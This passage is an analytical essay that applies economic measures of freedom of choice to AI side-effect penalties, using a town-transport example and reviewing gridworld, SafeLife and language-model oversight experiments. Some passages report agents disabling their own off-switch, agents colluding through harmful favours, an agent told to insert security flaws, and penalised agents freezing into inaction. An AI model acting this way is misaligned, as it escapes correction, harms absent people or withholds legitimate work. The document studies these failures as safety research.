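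Averages have a similar fault. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed sixteen points in a square and found that the average distance between them was greatest, at 0.91, with four points on each corner, compared with 0.71 for an even spread. They tested fourteen diversity measures against three requirements: the score should rise when items move apart, always rise when a non-duplicate replaces a duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the fourteen met all three. They constructed two measures that do, but computing them becomes impractical for large sets.

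Bossert and colleagues' procedure avoids van Hees's contradiction because its independence axiom is weaker. It gives {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} the same score of 3, as it surely should. Adding the two-week holiday raises the score of {1, 3} by 1, where it fills a gap, and the score of {3, 4} by 2, where it also widens the range. Van Hees took his results as support for this approach and for Nehring and Puppe's. I think he was right, so an option's distance from the set is not enough to determine how much it adds.

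### Who decides what is similar?

All these measures need someone to judge how alike two options are, and critics can object that this judgement brings back the values the measurer was trying to avoid. Bossert and colleagues hold that similarity is a matter of "objective judgment or social norms", not of any individual's opinion. For example, we can judge whether two political parties are similar by comparing their policies on tax, education, the environment and defence. But someone has to choose those issues, and a voter who cares only about abortion would choose differently.

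The same happens with the buses. Suppose the green bus is for women only. A mapmaker who sorts by type of vehicle will group it with the other two buses. But to a woman whom men have harassed on the red bus, the green bus is as different from the red one as the train is. If the robot uses the mapmaker's groups, it can block the green bus without penalty.

So these measures are not neutral, but judging similarity still takes much less information than knowing preferences. The robot only has to judge whether the difference between trains and buses matters, not which is better. People who disagree strongly about trains will mostly agree that the colour of a bus is trivial. The danger is that a few people may care a great deal about a difference the designer has never noticed.

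### Measuring freedom physically

Ian Carter replies by removing the judgement altogether. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that the extent of a person's freedom is physical, and that we can measure it by the space and time her possible actions take up. Van Hees notes that Carter also denies that diversity affects how much freedom someone has. If everyone uses the same units of space and time, describing a person's options more finely can't increase her freedom.

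This addresses the individuation problem. Smaller units raise everyone's count, but comparisons depend on the ratio between counts, which may stabilise as the units shrink, much as it does with volume. However, the result then depends on the street plan, which has little to do with why anyone would miss the train. If the three buses take different streets, they probably cover more ground than one bus and a train, so by this measure the robot should close the station. If they share a road, it should perhaps keep the station open.

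Physical measures work even less well for political freedoms. Marking a ballot paper moves a hand a few centimetres, so on a simple physical measure a prisoner might gain more freedom from a bigger exercise yard than from the right to vote. Carter's defenders can count an action's effects as well as the movement, but a single vote rarely changes the result. They can also say that the right to vote is a small amount of freedom with a very large value. That is consistent, but the robot would still be measuring the wrong thing, just as the chemical plant's penalty depended on the mass of its waste and not on how poisonous it was. Losing the train is worse than losing a colour of bus because some residents may want or need a train when no bus will do, and the length of the track doesn't measure that.

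## What can possible preferences tell us when the actual ones are unknown?

The repair robot doesn't know whether the resident wants the train, but it can be fairly sure that some people do, others would take any bus, and hardly anyone would rather hop home than walk. Several economists have built measures of freedom from this kind of knowledge. They start with a set of preference orderings, called *reference preferences*, any of which might be the person's own, and judge a set of options by how well it would serve those preferences.

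Economists have filled the set of possible preferences in different ways, though the mathematics is the same in each case. The set could contain every ordering that a reasonable person might have in the resident's position, or every ordering that people in her town do have. It could also contain the tastes she may have by the time she chooses, in which case the measure is about *flexibility*, the value of keeping options open because one's later preferences are uncertain.

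For the town, two reference preferences are enough to start with. A "train rider" prefers the train to any bus, and a "bus rider" prefers any bus to the train. Both are indifferent between the three buses.

### Options worth adding

Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, asked when a new option adds to a person's freedom. Barberà and colleagues set out their answer. An option is *significant* in a set if at least one reference preference ranks it strictly above everything else there. Jones and Sugden proposed two principles:

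- *Addition of significant options:* if x is significant once it has joined S, then S ∪ {x} ≻ S.
- *Addition of insignificant options:* if x is not significant once it has joined S, then S ∪ {x} ~ S.

These principles solve the robot's problem. The red and blue buses tie under both reference preferences, so adding the blue bus to the red one doesn't increase freedom, and neither does adding the green one. Set A therefore offers the same freedom as the red bus alone. Adding the train to the red bus does increase freedom, because the train rider likes the train best. So B offers more freedom than A, and we can conclude this without measuring how different a train is from a bus.

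Jones and Sugden also accepted the no-choice axiom, under which any two single options tie, and they proved that it conflicts with their two principles. Suppose that every reference preference ranks walking home above hopping home. Then:

{walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant

{hop} ~ {walk}, by the no-choice axiom

{walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant

Read from left to right, the chain implies that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself. The same proof works for any two options that all the reference preferences rank the same way. It doesn't work for the buses and the train, because the two riders disagree about them. But if the town also has a slow bus that everyone likes less than the red one, the conflict returns.

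So we have to give up one of the three conditions. Sen's hopping example is a reason to give up the no-choice axiom. Sugden later found a problem with another of the conditions, the addition of significant options. Someone with three options, none obviously better than the others, may have to think hard about which to take. If we add a fourth that is obviously better than all three, the choice no longer requires thought. Anyone who values freedom because choosing develops a person's judgement could say that the fourth option has reduced this person's freedom.

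The no-choice axiom is the one to drop when designing a side-effect penalty, because a robot that leaves someone able only to hop has done more harm than one that leaves her able only to walk.

### When every preference agrees

Foster proposed a ranking that drops it. His *unanimity ranking* applies indirect utility once for each reference preference and reports a result only if all of them agree:

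S ≽ T exactly when, under every reference preference, the best option in S is at least as good as the best option in T

B offers more freedom than A, because the train rider is better off with B and the bus rider is equally well off with either. The ranking also satisfies both of Jones and Sugden's addition principles. With the two riders' preferences as the reference preferences, it ranks 98 of the 105 pairs of sets in the town, while set inclusion ranks 50. Each of the seven unranked pairs compares the train alone with some selection of buses, and it seems right to leave those unranked.

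A person's possible preferences can all rank one set of options above another even if they disagree about every pair of single options. In Foster's example, Kamala wants films with a lot of dancing and few fights on some nights, and the reverse on others. Four films run from mostly dancing to mostly fighting, so her two orderings disagree about every pair. But whichever mood she is in, she is better off choosing from the two extreme films than from the two in the middle.

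This assumes that she knows her mood before she picks a film. If she has to book a week ahead, she can no longer hold tickets for both extremes, and a film from the middle may be the safer choice. Sen proposed a stricter ranking that suits this case, in which S ranks at least as high as T only if some single option in S is at least as good as everything in T under every reference preference. Foster finds this ranking less compelling, partly because it doesn't specify how the person chooses. It also leaves many more pairs unranked, and it doesn't rank the set of the two extreme films as equal to itself.

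A penalty must be a number, so Foster's second proposal is more useful to the robot. Say that a set *covers* an option if, under every reference preference, the set contains something at least as good. Foster counts the options that a set covers. A covers the three buses but not the train, since the train rider would miss it, so A scores 3. B covers all four options and scores 4. The resident's original four options also score 4, so the penalty is 1 for closing the station and 0 for blocking two buses, and the robot keeps the station open.

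The count never contradicts unanimity, because a set that is at least as good as another under every preference covers everything the other covers. Where the preferences disagree, I would trust the count much less. The red bus alone covers all three buses and scores 3, while the train alone covers only itself and scores 1. Nothing about the two riders justifies this difference, which arises because the mapmaker listed the buses separately. If the map showed a single bus service, the bus and the train would each score 1. This is the individuation problem again, except that a person's measured freedom now depends on how finely someone has described the options she *doesn't* have.

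### Counting the favourites

In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu, whose earlier theorem led to plain counting, proposed counting only the options in a set that at least one reference preference ranks best. This removes options that nobody would choose, but it still ranks A above B. A scores 3 because all three buses tie for best under both preferences, while B scores 2, one for the train and one for the red bus. The original set scores 4, so the robot closes the station, as it did under the counting rule.

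Pattanaik and Xu's count has a problem with ties. It includes any option that is at least as good as all the others in the set, so duplicates add to the total. Jones and Sugden's test excludes them because it requires an option to be better than all the others.

Clemens Puppe defined essential options using a freedom ranking, without reference preferences. He called an option *essential* in a set if removing it would reduce freedom, and he required every set to contain at least one essential option. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu examine when the two approaches match. They note that if an option counts as essential whenever some reference preference ranks it best, someone could object that removing one of two options tied for best does not reduce freedom. They suggest admitting only orderings without ties.

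That helps only if the ties are broken in the right way. Suppose that both riders, when indifferent, take red before blue and blue before green. Then A has one favourite and B has two, and the robot keeps the station open. But Puppe and Xu also show that strict orderings can reproduce the favourites of any ordering with ties, by breaking the ties in different ways. If one possible rider breaks ties in favour of red, another blue and another green, all three buses are favourites again. The designer still has to decide whether to include a preference for blue buses in the reference set.

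Counting favourites has a worse fault when used for a penalty, unrelated to ties. If the town opens a fast tram that both riders prefer to everything else, the tram becomes the only favourite and the resident's measured freedom drops from 4 to 1. A robot that destroyed the tram line would raise it back to 4.

Pattanaik and Xu had a second rule that avoids this. When it compares two sets, it leaves out any favourite in one set that is beaten, under every reference preference, by something in the other. The tram beats all the older options, so the set without it scores 0 against 1. Puppe and Xu characterise a related rule, which pools the two sets and counts how many of the essential options in the pool come from each. It also ranks the tram correctly, but it can go round in a circle. Take five possible residents. Three of them like the train best and then a particular bus, a different one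 for each. The fourth likes walking best and the fifth cycling, and both put the train second. Then the rule gives these results:

- The three buses beat walking and cycling, by 3 to 2.
- Walking and cycling beat the train, by 2 to 1.
- The train beats the three buses, by 1 to 0, because everyone prefers the train to any bus.

No assignment of numbers to sets can match a circle, so the rule can't supply a penalty.

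### Putting odds on preferences

The economist Kenneth Arrow agreed that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences", but held that a useful concept of freedom has to rank every pair of sets. In 1995 he proposed giving each reference preference a probability and a utility function, which attaches a number to each option. The freedom a set offers is then its expected indirect utility:

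U(S) = p₁ · max u₁(S) + p₂ · max u₂(S) + … + pₘ · max uₘ(S)

Here pⱼ is the probability that the person turns out to have preference j, and max uⱼ(S) is the utility of the best option in S under that preference.

Suppose the resident is equally likely to be either rider, and that a ride is worth 1 on the preferred kind of vehicle and 0 on any other. The original set of four options scores 1, as does B, and A scores 0.5. The penalty is then 0.5 for closing the station and 0 for blocking the buses. Unlike Foster's count, this measure doesn't change if the mapmaker divides the buses into finer categories.

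Under the formula, options that are equally valuable alone can be worth very different amounts in combination, because their combined value depends on whether one is good when the other is bad. In Foster's example, Kamala's first film has a utility of 5 on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, the second has 0 on both, and the third has −3 and 3. If the two moods are equally likely, each film alone is worth 0, but the first and second together are worth 2.5, the second and third 1.5, and the first and third 4.

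The drawback is that someone must supply the probabilities and the utilities. Foster points out that S is at least as good as T under every possible choice of probabilities exactly when the unanimity ranking also places S at least as high as T. (If S were worse than T under even one preference, putting all the probability on that preference would reverse the result.) So the robot can conclude that B is at least as good as A for these two riders without knowing the probabilities, but it needs them to decide how large the penalty should be.

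As used so far, Foster's count and Arrow's measure don't penalize the robot for blocking two buses, and neither does grouping similar options. Salvador Barberà and Birgit Grodal suggested a second reason to value flexibility that helps here. A person may be sure of her tastes but unsure which options will still be available when she wants them. For example, a restaurant may have run out of the dish she had in mind when she booked.

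Suppose each line in the town, including the train, breaks down on one day in ten, independently of the others. A bus rider can travel on 99.9% of days with three lines and on 90% with one. A train rider can travel by train on 90% of days if the station is open and on none if it is shut. Averaging the two riders, the original set scores about 0.95, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.90. Closing the station now lowers the score by 0.45 and blocking two buses lowers it by 0.05, which seems about right. Duplicate lines are valuable as spares, but each extra one adds much less than the last. These results depend on breakdowns being independent. If all the buses share a depot and a flood would stop them together, the second and third lines are poor spares.

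### What a taste for flexibility implies

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) shows that many rankings of sets amount to Arrow's measure. Kreps studied a person who first chooses a set and later picks one option from it. We see only how she ranks the sets. Kreps assumed that she can rank every pair of sets consistently, and added two conditions. First, adding options never makes a set worse. Second, if adding some options to a set makes no difference, adding them to a larger set that contains it makes no difference either. For example, if a second bus is useless to someone with a bus and a train, it must also be useless to someone with a bus, a train and a bicycle.

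Kreps proved that, when there are finitely many options, a ranking of sets of options meets these conditions exactly when it can be written in the form of Arrow's U. The person then ranks sets as if she had a list of possible future tastes, each with a utility function and a probability, and compared the utility she expects from choosing from each set. If she is certain of her tastes, the list has only one item and she ranks sets by indirect utility.

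The theorem shows that her choices are consistent with uncertainty about her future tastes, but not that she has these tastes in mind or is uncertain about anything. Someone who enjoys a long menu could also satisfy the conditions, and we could describe her as a person who doesn't know what she will want. The counting rule, which ranks sets by size, satisfies them too. A person who follows it therefore behaves as if she had a particular kind of uncertainty about her preferences, even if she claims to have assumed nothing about them.

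The tastes are also hard to infer from the ranking, because different lists can produce the same ranking. A 30% chance of losing 10 units of utility counts the same in the formula as a 60% chance of losing 5. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes this point about representations of Kreps's kind, in which a person's tastes can't be separated from her beliefs about how likely they are. He tries to separate them by letting her choices among sets depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enriched the things the person chooses among and obtained uniqueness results that were not possible in Kreps's model. Both methods need far more evidence about a person's choices than a repair robot will have about a passing resident, so the robot's reference preferences have to come from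 somewhere else.

### Ignorance leads back to counting

Foster showed that his measure reduces to counting the options in a set when the reference set includes every logically possible preference, as it would if a designer who knew little about the residents played safe and admitted them all. A set then covers only its own members, because for any option outside it, some ordering puts that option on top. If the reference set contains a single preference, a set covers everything no better than its best option, so counting what it covers gives the same ranking as indirect utility.

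It doesn't take many preferences to get there. The table starts with the bus rider and adds the train rider, then someone who cares only about the blue bus, and then someone who cares only about the green one. (Each of these last two is indifferent between all the other options.)

| Reference preferences | A: three buses | B: red bus and train | Unanimity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rider | 4 | 4 | Tie |
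| Bus rider and train rider | 3 | 4 | B |
| Also the blue-bus devotee | 3 | 3 | Unranked |
| Also the green-bus devotee | 3 | 2 | Unranked |
| Every possible preference | 3 | 2 | Unranked |

Two people with unusual tastes are enough to reverse the result, and after that no further preference changes the scores. In Foster's count, a set covers an option only if it does so under every reference preference, regardless of how many people have each preference or how much they care.

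A designer could use probabilities to give rare tastes a small weight, but one who knows nothing about people's tastes can't tell which are rare. Foster shows that Arrow's measure also reduces to counting options if every possible ordering is equally likely and the utility of an option is the number of options it is at least as good as. No option is special under these assumptions, so two sets of the same size score the same. An extra option always raises the score, because under some ordering it is better than anything already in the set.

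With four options and no ties, there are 24 orderings. Averaged over them, the best option in a set has a utility of 2.5 if the set has one option, 3.33 if it has two, 3.75 if it has three, and 4 if it has all four. A therefore beats B again, by 3.75 to 3.33. The ranking is the same as under plain counting, but the penalties are not in the same proportion. Closing the station costs 0.25 and blocking two buses costs 0.67, whereas counting gives 1 and 2. Each further option adds less than the one before, so two measures that always agree on the order can still give a robot different reasons to slow down or take a detour. (Some AI penalties average over randomly generated reward functions, which raises the same issue.)

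Foster takes the result to show that counting relies on unrealistic hidden assumptions. In the town, the train comes between the buses in 12 of the 24 orderings, so half of the imagined residents prefer one bus to the train and the train to another bus. Very few real people do, because someone who dislikes one bus usually dislikes the others for the same reasons. This is most of what we mean when we say that buses are similar. Treating every ordering as equally likely ignores that knowledge. The previous measures had to add it separately, as distances or groups, but a well-chosen set of reference preferences already contains it.

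### Who gets onto the list?

So the reference set can't be everything, and somebody has to choose it. Jones and Sugden admit the preferences of reasonable people, but they take the set as given and don't explain how to identify it. Barberà and colleagues point out that the person's own ordering may not be in it. Her freedom would then depend entirely on tastes that other people think she ought to have. (Sen, by contrast, gives the person's own preferences a central role.)

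If the reference set contains only the two riders, the robot can block the women-only green bus without penalty, however strongly the woman who relies on it objects. The resident begins with all four options, which cover every preference in any reference set, so adding a preference can raise the penalty under Foster's count but can never lower it. Any error from leaving people out therefore makes the robot's damage look smaller than it is.

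Using the preferences that people in the town actually have would at least put her on the list, but people's preferences can adapt to their circumstances. Bob came to prefer farming after the government banned medical education, so his preferences are no longer evidence that anyone wants to be a doctor. If everyone adapts as he did, the ban stops counting as a loss. A list of the preferences a reasonable person *could* have, drawn up independently of what people have got used to, would still include the wish to study medicine, provided that whoever draws up the list hasn't adapted too.

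It is right to include her, but under Foster's count someone who insists on the blue bus has an equal claim to a veto, and with both included the robot closes the station. Arrow's measure can do better. Suppose that 30% of possible residents are train riders, 66% are bus riders, 2% insist on the blue bus and 2% on the green, and that each of them loses 1 if their favourite is removed. Closing the station then has an expected loss of 0.30, and blocking the blue and green buses has an expected loss of 0.04. Now suppose that losing the green bus is twenty times as bad for those who depend on it, because they would have to give up their jobs. The expected loss from blocking the two buses rises to 0.42, and closing the station becomes the better repair.

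I think that reversal is correct if the figures are right, and a measure that ignores how much is at stake could not have produced it. We can estimate the odds from a survey, but we can't work out the figure of twenty from anyone's ranking of buses. That figure depends on what losing the bus would do to her life, which the designer has to find out or judge.

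## Which measure of freedom do existing side-effect penalties use?

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers proposed three side-effect penalties that protect options: relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward. A designer can use any of them without surveying people's preferences, because each has a built-in assumption about which goals are possible and how much each goal counts. In the town, whether the robot closes the station depends on that assumption.

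Krakovna and colleagues showed that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation share a form. If s′ is the baseline state and s is the actual one, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = the sum over x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over a list of things that might be worth having, and Vₓ(s) is how much of x the agent could get if it started from s and did its best. The weight wₓ sets how much x matters. The function f turns a change in Vₓ into a penalty, either for decreases only or for any change. Apart from f, this is Arrow's measure of freedom. The list corresponds to his reference preferences, Vₓ to the value of the best option under one of them, and the weights to their probabilities.

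### Relative reachability

One simple way to protect options is to penalise the agent whenever it can't get back to the baseline state. But an agent that breaks one vase can no more get back than an agent that breaks a hundred, so both pay the maximum. Krakovna and colleagues therefore looked at every state the agent might want to reach, not only the baseline. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

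R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ, when the agent takes the best route

where N is the number of steps to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ = 1, R is just the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average drop:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · the sum over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

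where |S| is the number of states. Every state has the same weight, 1/|S|, and the agent pays only for drops. If γ = 1, it pays only for irreversible changes. If γ is smaller, it also pays for making a state harder to get to.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the risk that designers specify an agent's reward incorrectly. Suppose the designers of a factory robot get its reward slightly wrong and correct it later. If the robot has broken the equipment in the meantime, the correction comes too late. To keep the agent able to pursue the corrected reward, whatever it turns out to be, the paper's method penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of *auxiliary* reward functions. The experiments used randomly drawn auxiliary functions that gave each state a reward between 0 and 1.

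For each auxiliary reward i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect over time after taking action a in state s. The agent's total reward is then

R(s, a) − λ · (the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) / (the sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing))

where R is now the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division is there because the units of a reward are arbitrary, and without it a designer who multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten would also multiply the penalty by ten.

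The argument for using random goals, even though they seem a poor guide to what anyone wants, is that abilities are correlated. Broken equipment hinders most things a robot might do in a factory, including the task its designers have in mind.

### The future-task reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argued that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase can't be asked to put flowers in it afterwards. So they added a reward for remaining able to do the next task, whatever it is:

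β · D · (the sum over tasks i of F(i) · Vᵢ(s))

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach one particular state, so Vᵢ is the reachability of that state. F(i) is the same for every state, 1/|S|.

In this form, the reward gives the agent the same incentive to take food away from a diner as a starting-state baseline does. To remove that incentive, the paper adds an imagined second agent that starts the future task from the state the baseline would have led to, and rewards the real agent only once both have reached the goal.

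If nothing in the world is random, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Suppose the real agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the imaginary one needs n′. The future-task reward is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The relative reachability penalty is γⁿ′ minus that same smaller number. The real agent can't influence γⁿ′, so maximizing the reward and minimizing the penalty lead to the same choices.

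### Equal weights amount to counting

Suppose the town has four states, one for each way the resident might get to work. Suppose also that the robot can bring about any of them before the repair, that it can't reverse a closure, and that γ = 1. Closing the station makes one of the four states unreachable, a loss of 1/4, while blocking two buses makes two unreachable, a loss of 2/4. The future-task reward falls by the same amounts, so the robot closes the station under either penalty.

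The equal weights cause this. In Arrow's terms, relative reachability assumes four equally common kinds of resident, each of whom wants one particular vehicle and has no use for the others, whereas in the last section a resident who wanted only the blue bus was a rare case.

If the designer had coded the buses as one state, there would be two states. The penalty would be 1/2 for closing the station and zero for blocking two buses, so the robot would leave the station open.

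Random rewards give the same result, up to a constant factor. If a random reward gives each outcome a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the best of k outcomes is worth k/(k + 1) on average. That is 0.80 for four outcomes, 0.75 for three and 0.67 for two. The losses from having three or two outcomes instead of four are exactly a fifth of those found earlier by averaging over all 24 preference orderings, since both calculations treat every option alike. This treats the resident's journey as a single choice and leaves out the scaling, which divides both losses by the same number.

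| Penalty | Close the station, buses as three states | Block two buses, buses as three states | Close the station, buses as one state | Block two buses, buses as one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability and future tasks | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average over random rewards | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0 |

The averages assume many random rewards. With only one, the robot's choice depends on which reward is drawn. A quarter of the time the reward is highest for the train, and the robot keeps the station open. Half the time it is highest for the blue or the green bus, and the robot closes the station. In the remaining quarter it is highest for the red bus, and neither repair is penalised.

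These penalties improve on a plain count in one respect. If the robot closes the station and opens a ferry, the resident still has four options, so a penalty on the drop in the count would be zero. Relative reachability calculates the loss state by state and then adds up the losses, so the new ferry doesn't offset the lost train. Krakovna and colleagues make this point against *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future surroundings. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, and so receive no penalty for the lost sushi.

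So far, each state of the town has recorded only one thing. A state normally describes everything in the environment at once, which makes the counts behave oddly. Suppose each state also records whether a vase in the town hall is intact. There are now eight states, and breaking the vase makes four of them permanently unreachable, a loss of 1/2. Closing the station is still a loss of 1/4. Breaking the vase causes twice the loss because the vase has only two conditions, while there are four ways to get to work.

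Relative reachability was meant to distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but it does so only weakly. In a room of a hundred vases, breaking one puts half of the possible arrangements out of reach, so breaking the other ninety-nine can at most double the loss. If the loss is instead measured by the best reachable reward, with rewards assigned to states at random, it can almost vanish. Ten vases make 1,024 states, and breaking one leaves 512. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a robot with time to reach any of these states will nearly always find one with a reward close to 1, and the expected best reward falls only from 0.9990 to 0.9981.

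### What the gridworld tests showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the Box test, taken from an earlier set, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box sideways and could still move it back, but the box and the agent could not both end up where they started. Either push therefore makes the exact starting state unreachable. Agents with the simple penalty for being unable to return took the shortest path and scored 0 with every baseline tested. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to the maximum of 1.

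Turner and colleagues tested agents for five side effects: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, disabling their own off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and stopping a pallet on its way to a human. Each agent earned 1 for the task, and the experimenters took off 2, without its knowledge, for the side effect. An agent with no built-in penalty failed the crate, human and off-switch tests. One with attainable utility preservation, 30 random rewards and a perfect model of its environment passed all five. As few as five random rewards were enough, which supports the argument that abilities are correlated.

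Relative reachability failed the vase and off-switch tests in the same comparison. These failures are weak evidence about whether it is better to measure reachable states or random rewards, because the version tested also used a cruder baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and their rule for which changes to penalize.

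In the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues added puzzles in which an agent collects coins from a board with boxes on it. The coins vanish when collected, so the task requires irreversible actions. On a board with two boxes, an agent with no penalty pushed an average of two into irrecoverable positions, and so did an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start. An agent with the future-task reward and a baseline, computed exactly, left an average of zero stuck. The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate reachability could handle three, but it left an average of 1.04 stuck. On the two-box board, it left an average of 0.53 stuck.

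These tests are small, and most of them offer the agent one route that does damage and one that does none. In the Box test both routes do some damage, but pushing the box into the corner does much more by almost any measure. Even set inclusion would rank the routes correctly in many of the others. None of the tests includes the choice that makes the town difficult, between destroying one distinctive thing and destroying two near-duplicates, so a penalty that counts states can score perfectly.

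### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns earn nothing and are easy to destroy. The side-effect score compares where green cells end up with where they would have been without the agent, averaging each over 1,000 time steps because the patterns keep moving. Each type of task has 100 fixed test levels.

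Some levels contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that measures based on reachability have trouble in these levels, because nearly every state the agent visits is unique. This is an extreme form of the individuation problem. If two boards that differ by one random cell count as two options, almost all the options the agent counts differ only in ways that nobody cares about.

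Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. Learning to pursue a purely random reward would take far too much practice in an environment with billions of states, so they let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the board into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue it, then learned the real task with a gradually increasing penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

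| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

This is a good result for a method that had no information about green cells, but it varied across tasks and depended on the choice of auxiliary reward. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned auxiliary reward with a random combination of the pixels, the agent did no better than an unpenalised one at removing red cells, though it still cut side effects by 48% on the task with spawners. A penalty for every changed cell produced fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation on two of the static tasks, but with spawners the agent usually received no reward.

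The learned number reflects whichever variation in the agent's observations while exploring was most useful to the network. This gives the auxiliary goal a structure that purely random rewards lack, but no one has checked that the structure matches anything people care about.

Strong penalties could also keep agents from doing their tasks. At the highest settings, the SafeLife agent stopped moving altogether. In the gridworlds, an agent with a penalty strength λ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and any chance of collecting the auxiliary rewards.

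### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can list the states of an office computer, let alone estimate how reachable each one is. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the shape of attainable utility preservation but replaced the value functions with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The penalty on an action is

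the sum over overseers i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. They also removed the need to guess λ. It rises after the agent does something undesirable and falls after it behaves, so that over time the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a target that the user chooses.

One test used a text adventure game with about five choices at each step and human labels for the unethical ones. Five small models, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, scored each action for a stronger model. Without the penalty, the stronger model's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In a second test, on software repair, weaker models also restrained a stronger agent that the experimenters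 had instructed to insert security flaws.

The method avoids the individuation problem because it has no list of states, but it no longer measures options. An overseer that looks for dishonesty will detect a lie that removes no options, and a panel without an overseer for transport might miss the closed station. The designer now decides what matters by choosing the overseers and their instructions.

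Other recent work also assesses side effects more directly than by counting the states an agent has put out of reach. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm, in the cases designed to invite it, from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from less cooperation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* recommends checking whether an agent stayed within what the user had authorised. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by whether someone can reverse them, which is practical, though reversibility alone doesn't distinguish deleting one file from deleting a hundred.

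Inaction remains a danger at this scale. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties in training, found that agents trained on a penalty without any reward for the outcome ended every run with no successes. Its method keeps the outcome reward dominant, penalises actions but not omissions, and adds a reward for doing the right thing instead.

### Three repairs, and who has to judge

Instead of weighting all states equally, relative reachability could give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues suggested this because people value some states much more than others. With a weight of 3 for the train and 1 for each bus, the penalty is 3/6 for closing the station and 2/6 for blocking two buses, so the robot leaves the station open.

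Someone must then decide how much it matters that each state stays reachable. In an environment with billions of states, people can judge only a few, and a model has to predict the rest. Even with unlimited feedback, weights on single states can't reflect that a bus is worth less to someone who has another. The penalty is 1/6 for blocking either the first bus or the last one, because this is weighted counting, which satisfies strong independence.

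Grouping similar states, as the designer did by coding the buses as one state, deals with that problem and needs only a judgement about which differences are trivial. For practical reasons, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a related approach that computes reachability over a set of representative states. Choosing one bus and one train as the representatives also groups the buses. But with grouping, the robot in the town with forty bus lines can again block thirty-nine of them without penalty.

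A penalty can give duplicates a small value by using attributes instead of states, as in Nehring and Puppe's measure of diversity. Let x range over attributes, and let Vₓ be 1 if some reachable state has attribute x and 0 otherwise. The general formula then penalizes the robot for the diversity it destroys. With the same values as before, the penalty for closing the station is twice the penalty for blocking two buses. The vase in the town hall becomes an attribute with its own value and no longer accounts for half of the total value. Choosing the attributes and their values is feasible for a town's transport but much harder for a whole household.

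The third repair is to sample more realistic goals. Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few relevant goals would be enough. If an agent first learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets, a penalty based on those skills would cover most of the ways it could wreck a factory.

For this to help in the town, the goals have to include some that several states can satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues defended single-state goals on the grounds that complex tasks break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both. This argument doesn't cover tasks that need only one of several things. If the robot blocks two of three buses, a resident who needs any one bus loses nothing, but a list of single-state goals counts two failures.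 The difference matters only when every available action makes some state unreachable and the penalty has to rank those losses. If the robot can keep every state reachable, every goal stays reachable too.

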